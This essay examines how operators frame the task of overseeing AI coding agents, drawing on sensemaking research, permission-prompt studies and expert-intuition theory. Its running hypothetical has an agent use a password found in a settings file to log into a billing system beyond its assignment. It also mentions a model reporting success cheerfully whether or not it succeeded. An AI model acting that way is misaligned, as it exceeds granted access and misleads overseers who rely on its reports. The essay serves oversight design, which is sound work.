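# How human operators frame the task when overseeing AI systems

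## What does it mean to frame the task of overseeing an AI system?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. People monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. They might correct an output, halt a process or pass a decision to someone more senior. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

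To oversee an AI system, a person must be able to stop it, not just watch it, and must understand what is happening well enough to know when to stop it.

Overseeing an AI system is also a separate task from the one the system does. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital where an AI tool analyses head scans for signs of bleeding and radiologists use its results to make a diagnosis. A senior radiologist oversees this work by auditing the diagnoses, and a safety officer does so by watching for changes in the tool's performance over time. These two have a different goal, which is to find the cases that the tool and its users got wrong. Someone who is excellent at reading scans may still be slow to notice that the tool's performance has declined.

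The two tasks are harder to keep apart when the system is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. Programmers use agents such as Claude Code and Codex to edit files and run commands on their own machines. An overseer is anyone who monitors an AI system and can intervene in what it does. An operator is an overseer who runs or supervises the system while it works, and is often the same person who gave the agent its task. A safety team is a group in an organisation that investigates a system's behaviour and decides whether to stop, restrict or release it.

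Operators encounter an agent's actions most directly through permission prompts, in which the agent asks a person to approve an action before taking it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where the agent, before writing a file, running a command or submitting a job, can show the user the proposed action and wait for the user to approve or reject it. The agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a write there could change the agent's own permissions.

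A permission prompt doesn't quite fit the idea of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer is by definition not a necessary link in the ordinary chain of decisions, but stands outside it, prepared to monitor it and intervene if necessary. An operator who must click yes before anything happens is a link in that chain. On this view, the click is part of oversight only when the operator is also following what the agent does and is ready to act on it. It therefore matters what the operator thinks the click is for.

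### What a frame does

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines oversight as the capacity to "monitor, interpret, and intervene". Interpretation depends on a frame, which is a person's working account of a situation. It determines what they look for and what they count as evidence. An operator's frame covers what the agent is doing, what could go wrong and what the operator's own job is.

The term "frame" comes from the data/frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed to explain how people make sense of events. Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006), in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, write that people always begin with some viewpoint, or frame, however minimal, and that it can take the form of a story, a map or a script. Frames "define what count as data", so people don't collect neutral facts first and interpret them afterward. *Data-Frame Theory*, a page on Klein's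 website, adds that frames guide the search for more data.

Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* quotes an example of this from a 2007 paper by Klein and other colleagues. During a US Marine Corps exercise, a young sergeant overlooking a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank move along a trail and take cover, and he reported it to headquarters. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank. He knew that tanks tend not to operate alone, so he looked where a second one would probably be and found it. He continued this way until he had located a whole camouflaged tank company and then its supply post.

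Both men were looking at the same desert. With his frame, the general knew where to look and could treat the position of one tank as evidence about the positions of others. The frame would also bring different actions to mind, because a commander has different options against a company blocking a choke point than against a single vehicle. The story illustrates the theory but does not test it, and the general's frame turned out to be right. If the tank had been a lone straggler, the same frame would have led him to search for tanks that were not there.

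Misframing is acting on a frame that does not fit the situation, such as checking an output when the risk lies in the actions that produced it. Even a careful operator can misframe a task by reading every line of an agent's final report, finding it accurate, and missing a damaging command that the agent ran an hour earlier.

### The framing effect is something else

In the psychology of choice, "framing" has a narrower meaning than it has here. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The certain option was chosen by 72%. They then described the same two programmes to 155 other people in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would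 die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

This is the framing effect: wording the same outcomes as gains or as losses shifts people's preference between them.

An operator's frame resembles what Tversky and Kahneman call a "decision frame", the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies involved in a choice. They hold that a decision frame depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the person's norms, habits and character, and the same is true of an operator's frame. But in their disease problem, people have all the relevant facts and both descriptions are true, so the error is that they choose inconsistently. An operator rarely has all the facts, and her frame determines which ones she gathers. Her frame can also be false, and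 evidence could then show her that it is.

A single permission prompt can involve both a framing effect and a problem with the operator's frame. Operators show a framing effect if they approve a request to "remove 1,200 duplicates" more readily than a request to "delete 1,200 customer records" when both describe the same operation. An operator who never asks which database the records are in has a problem with her frame, in the sense used here.

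### An invented example: the customer records

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's sales database has 40,000 customer records, including many duplicates from years of careless imports. An operator gives an AI agent one assignment: find the duplicates and merge them. The agent reads through the tables for twenty minutes and writes a script. The operator then sees a permission prompt for the command `python3 merge_customers.py`.

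The prompt doesn't show two things about the script. It treats any two records with the same email address as one customer, so a father and daughter who share an address would become one person. After finishing with the sales database, it also logs in to the company's billing system, using a password the agent found in a settings file, and merges the records there. Nobody asked for that, but the agent need not be malicious. Billing records that no longer match the sales records would be a nuisance, so merging both looks like a helpful next step.

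The prompt is realistic. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, finds that most prompts in products people use show a raw command on a single line, and it counts these among the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes almost the same situation, in which a prompt to run a file named `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts of this kind contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper examines.

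What the operator does next depends on what she takes the prompt to be.

**A routine approval.** Perhaps she has approved thirty prompts this morning and sees her job as keeping the work moving. She reads the one line on the screen and is satisfied because the filename mentions merging customers, which is what she asked for. She misses the shared email addresses and the billing system because both are in a file she has no reason to open.

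This frame is probably common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The figure doesn't prove this, because most prompts probably do concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the company was making a case for replacing prompts with an automated check. It is more suggestive that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The same people seem to think about plans more than prompts, which they treat as something to get past, although plans also leave more room for differences of taste.

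The automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic subscriptions since August 2026, so many operators now see far fewer prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which could well include changes to a live customer database.

Now suppose that the operator is a conscientious programmer who treats the prompt as a request for code review and checks whether the script is correct. She opens the file, reads the matching rule and tries the script on a copy of a hundred records, looking for sensible merges and a run without errors. She has a good chance of catching the mistaken merge of the father and daughter, and she would have the agent fix the rule. When she reads the lines that log in to the billing system, she checks only that the connection works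 and that the script closes it afterwards. Both are true, so she approves an improved script that still accesses the billing system, which nobody asked the agent to do.

She has been diligent throughout, so this is a clear case of misframing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks. It also reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. The rest may watch their agents act, but they have no record to go back to if they were watching for the wrong thing.

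An operator can frame the task as checking that the agent is still within its assignment. She first rereads her own instruction, then looks through the script for the systems it touches and the passwords it uses, ignoring most of the rest. She would be reassured if the script touched only the sales database. Instead, she immediately notices the billing login, which leads her to consider actions that a yes-or-no prompt does not suggest, such as removing the billing step, changing the password, or finding out what else the agent has opened today.

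Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that practitioners consider whether an action fits the task, among other things, when deciding on a permission request, so the frame is familiar to people who do this work. They also recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and the billing login is a case where the two differ. But people who know the question matters may still fail to ask it at the right moment. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which overreached. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

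An operator who checks only whether an action is within the assignment would allow a script that stays inside the sales database but merges the father's record with the daughter's. Routine approval is the right frame for a command that lists the files in a folder, and an operator who investigated every such request would get little use out of the agent. Whether a frame is good depends on the situation, but the operator has to choose one before she knows what the situation is.

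A safety team would face the same difficulty later. If customers complained about their bills, the team could first suspect a faulty script, an inattentive operator or an agent that exceeded its assignment, and it would check different records in each case.

Older terms from research on automation describe some of what can go wrong here. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor automation instead of doing the work. All three are relevant to the operator, but none fully explains why a careful person would open the file, study the matching rule and overlook the login. Explaining that requires knowing how people form their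 frames, when those frames fail and what corrects them.

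## How do people build and revise their understanding of a situation?

Sensemaking is the process of fitting evidence to a frame and a frame to the evidence. The data/frame theory divides this process into steps. Gary Klein's research company developed the theory in a project for the US Army between 2001 and 2004, and Klein, Phillips, Rall and Peluso described it at length in a 2007 chapter. People usually start making sense of a situation because something has surprised them, according to the project's final report, *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007). They pick out one or two striking facts, never more than three or four, as "anchors" for a first frame.

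An example in the 2007 chapter, which Commoncog reproduces, describes an Army captain trying to explain why two helicopters had collided on a training exercise. At first he knew only that it had happened at night, so he suspected a problem with night-vision goggles. Then he heard that the weather had been bad and thought the pilots had flown into cloud. When he learned that one helicopter had been carrying a load in a sling, he decided that it had been too heavy to slow down in time. He still couldn't see why the least agile aircraft had been flying at the back. He kept looking for an explanation until he found out that a change in the wind had forced the group to switch to an approach they had never rehearsed, which put the loaded helicopter last.

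### From a first frame to a new one

According to the theory, once people have a frame, they may elaborate it, question it, preserve it, compare it with a rival frame, seek a new one, or reframe. They need not do all six, or do them in that order.

Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, follow a trainee pilot called Joe through most of the cycle. He was flying a small Cessna alone to an airport about 45 minutes to the south. His frame was his flight plan, and he elaborated it by matching the towns and runways below him to his map. When they didn't quite match, he preserved his frame by explaining the discrepancies away. The first town looked too large, so he assumed it had grown since the map was made. The first runway was 20 or 30 degrees off the angle he expected, but this didn't bother him.

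About half an hour into the flight, the pilot passed a runway that was more than 45 degrees off and began to question the frame. He checked his instruments, which showed he was on course, and flew on. Then he noticed trees. He believed farmers had cleared all the flat land in Ohio, so he concluded he was over hills, and his map showed higher ground to the east. But he did not accept that he was lost until he reached the Ohio River and saw bends and smokestacks that he could not explain away. He looked for a new frame, using the river as its anchor, and worked out that he was 30 to 40 miles east of his route. Mechanics later found that his directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees.

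Unlike Joe, a neonatal nurse whose account appears in the 2007 chapter held two frames at the same time. She noticed that a premature baby who was usually alert lay limp when her mother held her, although the monitors showed nothing wrong. Over the next few hours, the nurse kept open the possibility that the baby was well while she collected signs of an infection, such as grey skin and more frequent pauses in breathing. At first she attributed one sign, undigested food, to the mother having held the baby. She knew that the baby was in trouble before the laboratory confirmed an infection.

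### One line of code, three responses

The operator in the customer-records example can build her frame from three cues: her instruction, a filename that mentions merging customers, and a morning of uneventful approvals. She concludes that the agent is merging duplicates in the sales database. She elaborates this frame by reading how the script matches records. Near the end of the script, she finds a line that updates a table called `billing_accounts`, which was not part of the assignment.

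She could preserve her frame. Sales databases often hold some billing details, so she might reason that the table belongs to the database she named and that the agent has to update it to keep the merged records consistent. Sieck and colleagues call this kind of argument a "knowledge shield". At many companies the argument would be correct, but she would be wrong to approve the script without checking which database the table is in.

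Or she could question the frame without giving it up. The script might be at fault, or she might have misremembered how the databases are organised. To find out, she needs diagnostic evidence, meaning an observation that is more likely if there is a fault than if there isn't, or the reverse. The table's name is weak evidence because either system could contain a table with that name. The script's logins to a second system are much stronger evidence, because a script that stays in the sales database has no need to log in anywhere else.

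If the operator decides that the agent has gone beyond its assignment, she has reframed the situation, and facts she had passed over become important. Ten minutes earlier, the agent opened a settings file, which she took for routine reading. Now she suspects that it found a password there, so she stops checking whether the merge is correct and starts asking what else the agent has opened. Sieck and colleagues describe this recovery of discarded data as part of reframing.

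The line of code is the same in all three cases. Her response depends partly on what she already knows, such as which tables belong to which system and whether agents tend to use passwords they come across.

### What experts know that novices don't

Klein's team expected experts to use more complex reasoning than novices. They recruited six experienced and six inexperienced specialists in Army information operations, a field that includes public messaging, and showed them reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. In one scenario, a neglected sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, but the clues were scattered among irrelevant messages. Participants read the reports one at a time and explained what they thought was happening.

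The experts and novices inferred causes from effects, and effects from causes, in much the same way. The experts drew more connections between reports and were more likely to doubt the reports' quality, while the novices more often dismissed important signals as noise. Phillips and Battaglia concluded that experts do better because they can build richer frames. Experts have more "fragmentary mental models", the theory's term for small pieces of knowledge about cause and effect, such as Joe's rule about trees in Ohio.

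Sieck and colleagues later analysed transcripts from 11 participants and again found little difference between experts and novices. Experts devoted 64% of their sensemaking remarks to elaborating a frame and 32% to questioning one, compared with 61% and 37% for novices. With so few participants, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. The novices were also new only to information operations; they had served in the Army for an average of 18 years. More importantly, the coders found no remarks describing an anomaly, so the analysis provides little evidence about how either group handles anomalies.

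A further experiment did confront people with an anomaly, and the groups responded differently. The 60 participants (20 laypeople, 23 trained novices and 17 people with field experience) read about a bus that took Serb students to college in Kosovo. US forces had gradually withdrawn its armoured escort, and the number of riders had fallen from at least 60 a day to 10. People with field experience were three to four times as likely as the others to ask why the students had stopped riding, or whether someone else was making the decision for them. The students' mothers were keeping them off the bus, but only three participants suggested that families were behind it, and field experience made no difference to whether people suggested this.

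The claim that experts and novices reason in the same way is slightly too strong, since experienced people seem to ask better questions about an anomaly. But those questions may come from knowledge of the field. For example, a specialist in influencing people has good reason to ask who makes the decisions.

Phillips and Battaglia's work on training also suggests that knowledge of the particular situation matters most. They had expert mentors coach Marine lieutenants through simulated infantry ambushes, each of which could go wrong differently. The lieutenants improved when the test featured a trap they had trained on, but practice with one kind of trap did not help them anticipate another, even with the same terrain and mission. If overseers learn the same way, an operator would gain more from studying how agents have exceeded their assignments than from general advice to stay alert.

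### Garden paths

Fixation means keeping a frame by explaining away evidence that should have overturned it. People are prone to it on a "garden path", where early cues suggest a wrong frame and the evidence against it arrives later. Thirty harmless permission prompts in a row could create this situation for an operator. According to Commoncog's account of the theory, a flawed anchor is harder to recover from the earlier it enters a person's thinking, and a fact that anchors one frame is difficult to reuse in another. For example, once Joe had identified a town as a waypoint on his route, he was unlikely to see it as evidence that he was somewhere else.

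Phillips and Battaglia describe a 1984 experiment in which Feltovich and colleagues gave physicians cases where the patient's history showed that the textbook interpretation of a test result was wrong. The more experienced doctors took the history into account and made the correct diagnosis, while the less experienced ones followed the textbook.

Expert doctors guard against misdiagnosis partly by grouping diseases with similar symptoms and ruling them out one at a time. Commoncog points out that this works because the human body changes little over a doctor's career. AI agents change much faster, so a list of likely faults that operators drew up for last year's agents could omit the fault causing a problem now.

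### The anaesthesia trainees

A study of trainee anaesthetists suggests that people who try to avoid fixation by considering more explanations can also fail. Jenny Rudolph carried out the study for research she completed in 2003, and Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009) developed a theory from it in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008), a draft of the same work, gives the details.

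Rudolph observed 39 advanced anaesthesia residents in a fully equipped simulated operating room, where the patient was a computer-controlled mannequin. Each resident took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because mucus was partly blocking her breathing tube. The residents had evidence against every other explanation, including plausible ones such as an asthma attack or a collapsed lung. Rudolph recorded what they said, which tests they ran and which treatments they tried, then reviewed the video with them.

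Rudolph sorted the residents into four groups. Two were "stalled" and could hardly come up with a diagnosis to act on. Eleven were fixated. They settled quickly on a wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it, often repeating the same treatment. The largest group, 17 residents, did what she called "diagnostic vagabonding", jumping from one plausible diagnosis to the next without testing any of them properly. The remaining nine were "adaptive". They worked through several steps of treatment for a diagnosis, ruled it out if the treatment failed, and moved on. All nine identified the blocked tube, and seven resolved the problem.

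| Pattern | Residents | Diagnoses considered (average) | Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) | Different treatment steps per diagnosis (average) | Resolved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The vagabonding residents considered more diagnoses than the adaptive ones did, but none of the vagabonding residents fixed the problem. The adaptive residents stood out because they tested each idea more thoroughly. Rudolph defined the patterns after seeing how the residents behaved, so we should expect the averages to differ between them. The study also covers only one medical problem. The finding that vagabonding was more common than fixation is still striking.

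Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model to explain how the patterns could arise. A simulated doctor begins with a leading diagnosis whose plausibility is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Her treatment steps produce new cues, which count for or against the diagnosis. As she becomes more confident, she gives new cues less weight, which makes it easier for her confidence to grow further. Meanwhile, an alternative diagnosis gains plausibility. If it overtakes the leading one, she switches to it and starts again with its first treatment step.

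In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right. The researchers varied how strongly the doctor's confidence reduces the weight she gives to new cues. When the effect is strong, she stays with the first diagnosis and never reaches the fourth. When it is weak, she reaches the correct diagnosis but abandons it, because another alternative catches up before her treatment has produced enough confirming evidence. At a moderate setting, she drops the three wrong diagnoses and keeps the right one. Acting faster can also keep a doctor from vagabonding (moving from one diagnosis to another without settling), because the confirming evidence arrives sooner.

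In this model, some stubbornness is useful. But Morrison and colleagues built the model to reproduce patterns that Rudolph had already observed, and they acknowledge that it can produce the same behaviour in more than one way. For example, fixation also appears if the doctor is slow to think of alternatives. The model shows that a single mechanism could account for the patterns, but it doesn't show that this mechanism caused them.

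An operator who finds the `billing_accounts` line could also fail by vagabonding. She might suspect an odd table name, then a bug, then a stolen password, without following up on any of them. She needs to pick one explanation and do the check that could rule it out. Telling her to keep an open mind would not help.

### Weick's account: groups, action and hindsight

The data/frame theory is mostly about an individual trying to understand events. The organisational theorist Karl Weick, whose 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations* made the term "sensemaking" prominent, was more interested in groups. In his account, people act on a story that is merely plausible, and work out what they were dealing with largely afterwards, by looking at the results and discussing them. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, quote a 2005 paper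 by Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld: "if plausible stories keep things moving, they are salutary". Action produces new information, which people can use to improve the story.

Morrison and colleagues think this is too optimistic, because in many studies of fixation the correction never happens. One of their examples is the 1949 wildfire at Mann Gulch in Montana, which killed 13 firefighters and which Weick himself analysed. The men had managed ravine fires before and believed they could manage this one. Weick called what happened a collapse of sensemaking. Morrison and colleagues argue instead that people in such disasters continue to make sense of events, but in a distorted way. The disagreement matters in practice because someone whose sensemaking has collapsed will probably look confused, which a colleague may notice, while someone who is fixated can look calm and busy.

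Klein's group also sees action as a way to learn. Phillips and Battaglia call this "shaking the tree" and give the example of a naval commander who could not tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. He locked his weapon sights on it, and when the pilot turned away, he judged the aircraft hostile but not an immediate threat. An operator has to choose such actions more carefully. Approving the script would show her what it does to the billing system, but only after it had done the damage. Running it on copies of both databases, cut off from the real ones, would give her much of the same information safely.

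Weick's emphasis on hindsight suits a safety team better than an operator, since the team often starts work after the event and has to agree on what happened. One person's frame can also spread through a group. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* (Attfield, Fields and Baber) describes a military training exercise in which radio operators intercepted messages and a colleague worked out where the signals came from. An analyst then built up a picture of the opposing force, and the conclusions determined what the radio operators should listen for next. A safety team could easily fall into a similar loop. If its leader suspects a faulty script, investigators will search the script and report what they find there, without anyone checking the passwords.

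Attfield and colleagues also object that the data/frame theory largely leaves out values and goals. This is a serious gap for oversight, because two operators could agree on every fact about the billing login and still disagree about whether it was their job to stop it.

### Does the theory predict when someone will reframe?

Klein and colleagues claimed in 2006 that their theory offered testable hypotheses that were not obvious. Commoncog highlights the hypothesis that experts commit to a frame early and then correct it quickly, so a single expert who keeps an open mind instead would show that the theory needs revising. But Commoncog also advises anyone who finds such an expert to check that the person is really a top performer, which makes counterexamples rather easy to dismiss.

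Sieck and colleagues call the developers' own evidence "quite mixed". Experts in the Bosnia study hedged less than novices, which fits with early commitment, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In another experiment, the same 60 people who read about the bus considered an Afghan governor whose loyalties were unclear. Of those with field experience, 59% wanted to suspend judgement until they had more evidence, compared with 30% of the laypeople. Those with field experience also considered more explanations than the trained novices did. This looks a lot like keeping an open mind, though the two raters agreed only 56% of the time on who had suspended judgement.

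Even if experts do commit early, we cannot predict from that when a given person will change her mind. Joe ignored a runway that was 20 or 30 degrees off and began to worry at 45. The theory describes both reactions well, but nobody could have used it to predict that 45 degrees would be enough. If he had explained away the 45-degree difference as well, the theory would have had a term for that too. Klein's team also expanded their list from four activities to six as they reviewed more incidents, so the final version's good fit with those incidents is not an independent test.

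The theory's defenders can partly answer this objection. People question a frame when events violate the expectations that come with it, and experts have more specific expectations, so experts should notice trouble and question the frame sooner. Researchers can test this prediction. The bus experiment gives it some support, since people with field experience asked the important questions sooner, or at least more often. The experiment does not show that they were better at finding the right frame.

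Klein and his co-authors also reject the charge that people who look for supporting evidence are simply biased. In a passage of the 2007 chapter that Commoncog quotes, they argue that a person may need a rival frame before she can search for evidence against her own. This seems right, and it explains why the nurse looked for signs of infection only after she had thought of infection. But the same passage cites a study of intelligence analysts who happened to read misleading articles first, which often distorted the rest of their analysis. The analysts ended up with the wrong answer, whether or not one calls that a bias.

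Morrison and colleagues' model comes closer to predicting when someone will reframe a situation, because its simulated doctor switches diagnoses when the alternative becomes more plausible than the leading one. To apply the model to a real person, researchers would have to measure in advance how much she discounts new evidence as she grows more confident. Morrison and colleagues call for more data on how plausibility changes as evidence comes in.

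For now, the prediction about expectations is the most useful for an operator. It suggests that before opening a script, she should decide which systems it is allowed to change, so that a line touching any other system surprises her.

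## When can an expert's quick recognition be trusted?

Experienced people rarely list their expectations before they act. The expectations tend to come to mind when they recognise the kind of situation they are in, often with an idea of what to do. Gary Klein and his colleagues described this process in the 1980s, well before they worked on the data/frame theory, and called it a recognition-primed decision. After recognising the situation, the expert thinks of one action and tests it by imagining how it would go.

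An operator with thirty permission prompts to review in a morning cannot analyse each one at length. She will rely on her sense of which prompts look normal, and whether she should trust that sense depends on how she acquired it.

### How recognition leads to a decision

Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, writes that recognition gives an expert the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen next, plausible goals and a typical action. All four appear in an account of a fire at a plastics factory, one of the incidents that Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, collected from fire commanders. The commander took it for a simple fire. His goal was to hit the seat of the fire, so he aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and watched the smoke's colour. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds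 if the water was reaching the flames. When it did not, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

The typical action is sometimes a bad one, so experts often run through it in their heads first, which Klein calls mental simulation. Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the metal supports of a highway sign. The standard harness straps on from the front, so he imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the harness. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reason, and couldn't think of a simple enough way to use it differently. He then remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which his crew could fasten from behind, and decided to use one less than a minute after arriving.

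He considered the options one at a time, without comparing them, and stopped at the first that seemed workable. The economist Herbert Simon called this strategy satisficing.

In his mental simulation, though, he had overlooked that ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped through hers as the crew guided her down, but a second crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope around her wrists. This hadn't occurred to him because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue tools.

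The model has three variants. In a simple match, the expert recognises the situation and acts. In the second variant, the situation is unclear, so she has to diagnose it first, for instance by imagining what events could have led to what she sees. In the third, she understands the situation but has doubts about the action, so she imagines carrying it out and then does it, adapts it or drops it.

An operator might use all three in one morning. She approves a command that lists the files in a folder as soon as she sees it. She has to diagnose the `billing_accounts` line, because she can't tell what the script is doing until she works out which database the table is in. Once she decides that the script does more than it should, she might imagine deleting the billing step and realise that a later step depends on it.

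### The fireground study

In a study first presented in 1986, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about incidents that had been challenging or out of the ordinary. Each commander told the story from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back through it on a timeline. At each decision point, they asked what the commander had noticed, what else he could have done and why he chose as he did.

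The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. At 127 of them (81%), the commanders recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it. They compared options at 18 (16 by a slightly different count elsewhere in the report) and had to invent an option at 11. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

The 81% figure depends on what the researchers counted as a decision. They included any moment when at least two courses of action existed, even if the commander had thought of only one. Interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives, including ones that only a foolish novice would consider. Many of the commanders did not feel they had been making decisions.

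One of the fires burned for a week at an oil pumping station, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They compared options at 8 of its 22 decision points, whereas commanders at the other incidents did so at 10 of 134. This fits the idea that people compare options when they can't recognise the situation. But the firefighters at the pumping station also had more time and made many of their decisions in groups, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to inexperience.

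The study's main weakness is that it relied on memory. Eleven of the incidents had happened more than three years before the interview, and a commander who had briefly weighed two options could easily have forgotten doing so. People also can't always explain their own thinking. The researchers inferred much of what they coded and did not formally measure whether different coders would agree. But to avoid leading the commanders towards the recognition account, they first asked questions designed to draw out any deliberate comparison.

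Later researchers relied less on memory. Klein describes a 1995 experiment in which he and other colleagues found that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance would predict. Johnson and Raab replicated the result in 2003. This tests the model more directly, but beating chance is a fairly low bar because many legal chess moves are terrible. *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, by Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes, used simulated fires instead of remembered ones. *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, by Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), used first-person video from real incidents in the UK. The researchers coded the video independently and also showed it to the commanders to guide their recall. They found marked departures from the step-by-step process that official guidance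 assumed.

Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide but not whether their decisions were correct, so their work leaves open whether an expert's quick recognition can be trusted. A later simulation suggests that commanders can misjudge what a situation calls for. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) put 43 UK incident commanders through simulated emergencies. UK guidance provides standard procedures for routine incidents and lets commanders depart from them under certain conditions, such as a risk to life. The commanders were less likely to depart from the procedures in the emergency that permitted it than in the one that called for following them.

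### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Klein spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions, while Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Tversky on the framing effect was discussed earlier, devoted much of his to intuitions that were wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

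Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions necessary for developing skilled intuition. The first is an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

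Firefighting meets both conditions reasonably well. A building that is about to collapse usually shows signs of it, and a commander soon finds out if he has misread them. Picking stocks fails the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can be valid without being certain. A good poker player loses plenty of hands, but her bets improve with practice.

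Someone who meets the conditions for one task is not necessarily an expert at a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. For example, auditors who are good at judging accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

Experts can't sense the limits of their own skill. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, rather than on its quality. Several weak clues that repeat the same information can make a person very confident. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring a person's confidence and asking whether the environment has valid cues and whether the person has had the chance to learn them.

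This advice is sound, but it can be hard to follow in a new field, where it may not be obvious whether the cues are valid. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, which took fifteen years to show that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

### Does overseeing AI agents meet the conditions?

Kahneman and Klein's conditions give several reasons to doubt an operator's sense that an AI agent is behaving normally, though the two were not writing about such agents.

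Developers replace their models every few months, so a cue that an operator has learned may stop working. Suppose she has learned that her agent writes unusually long explanations when it has failed to fix a bug. The next model might write the same short, cheerful summary whether or not it has succeeded, and she would see nothing on the screen to show that her cue no longer worked. Even in firefighting, which changes far less, something new can mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire where the structure's heat shielding had suffered unexpected damage.

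Feedback is an even bigger problem. If the operator approves the script that logs in to the billing system, she may see nothing go wrong that day and remember it as one more prompt that turned out fine. Customers might complain about their bills weeks later, and the company might never trace the complaints to her approval. If she rejects an action, she rarely finds out whether it would have done harm.

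The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked environments" for settings that teach people the wrong intuitions. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so made his hunches come true by infecting the patients he had picked out. An operator's situation is less misleading, since her approvals don't create false evidence that she was right. But if she hears nothing after an approval, she can't tell from that whether it was good or bad.

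Polish is also weaker evidence of quality in a language model's output than in a person's work. When a colleague submits tidy code with clear comments, the tidiness is some evidence of care, because it took effort. A language model can produce equally tidy code even when the logic is wrong. Operators who learned from human colleagues to associate polish with quality will probably keep doing so when they review a model's output.

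However, much of what an operator needs to recognise concerns the task, which a new model doesn't change. A script that logs in to a second system deserves a closer look whether a person or an agent wrote it. Someone who has cleaned up after a careless merge knows that families share email addresses. She may well have learned this from angry phone calls, which are prompt and clear feedback. Programmers also get fast feedback on many of their mistakes, because the code crashes or fails a test. Researchers who ran an experiment with a coding agent reported a link between programming skill and the faults that people detected.

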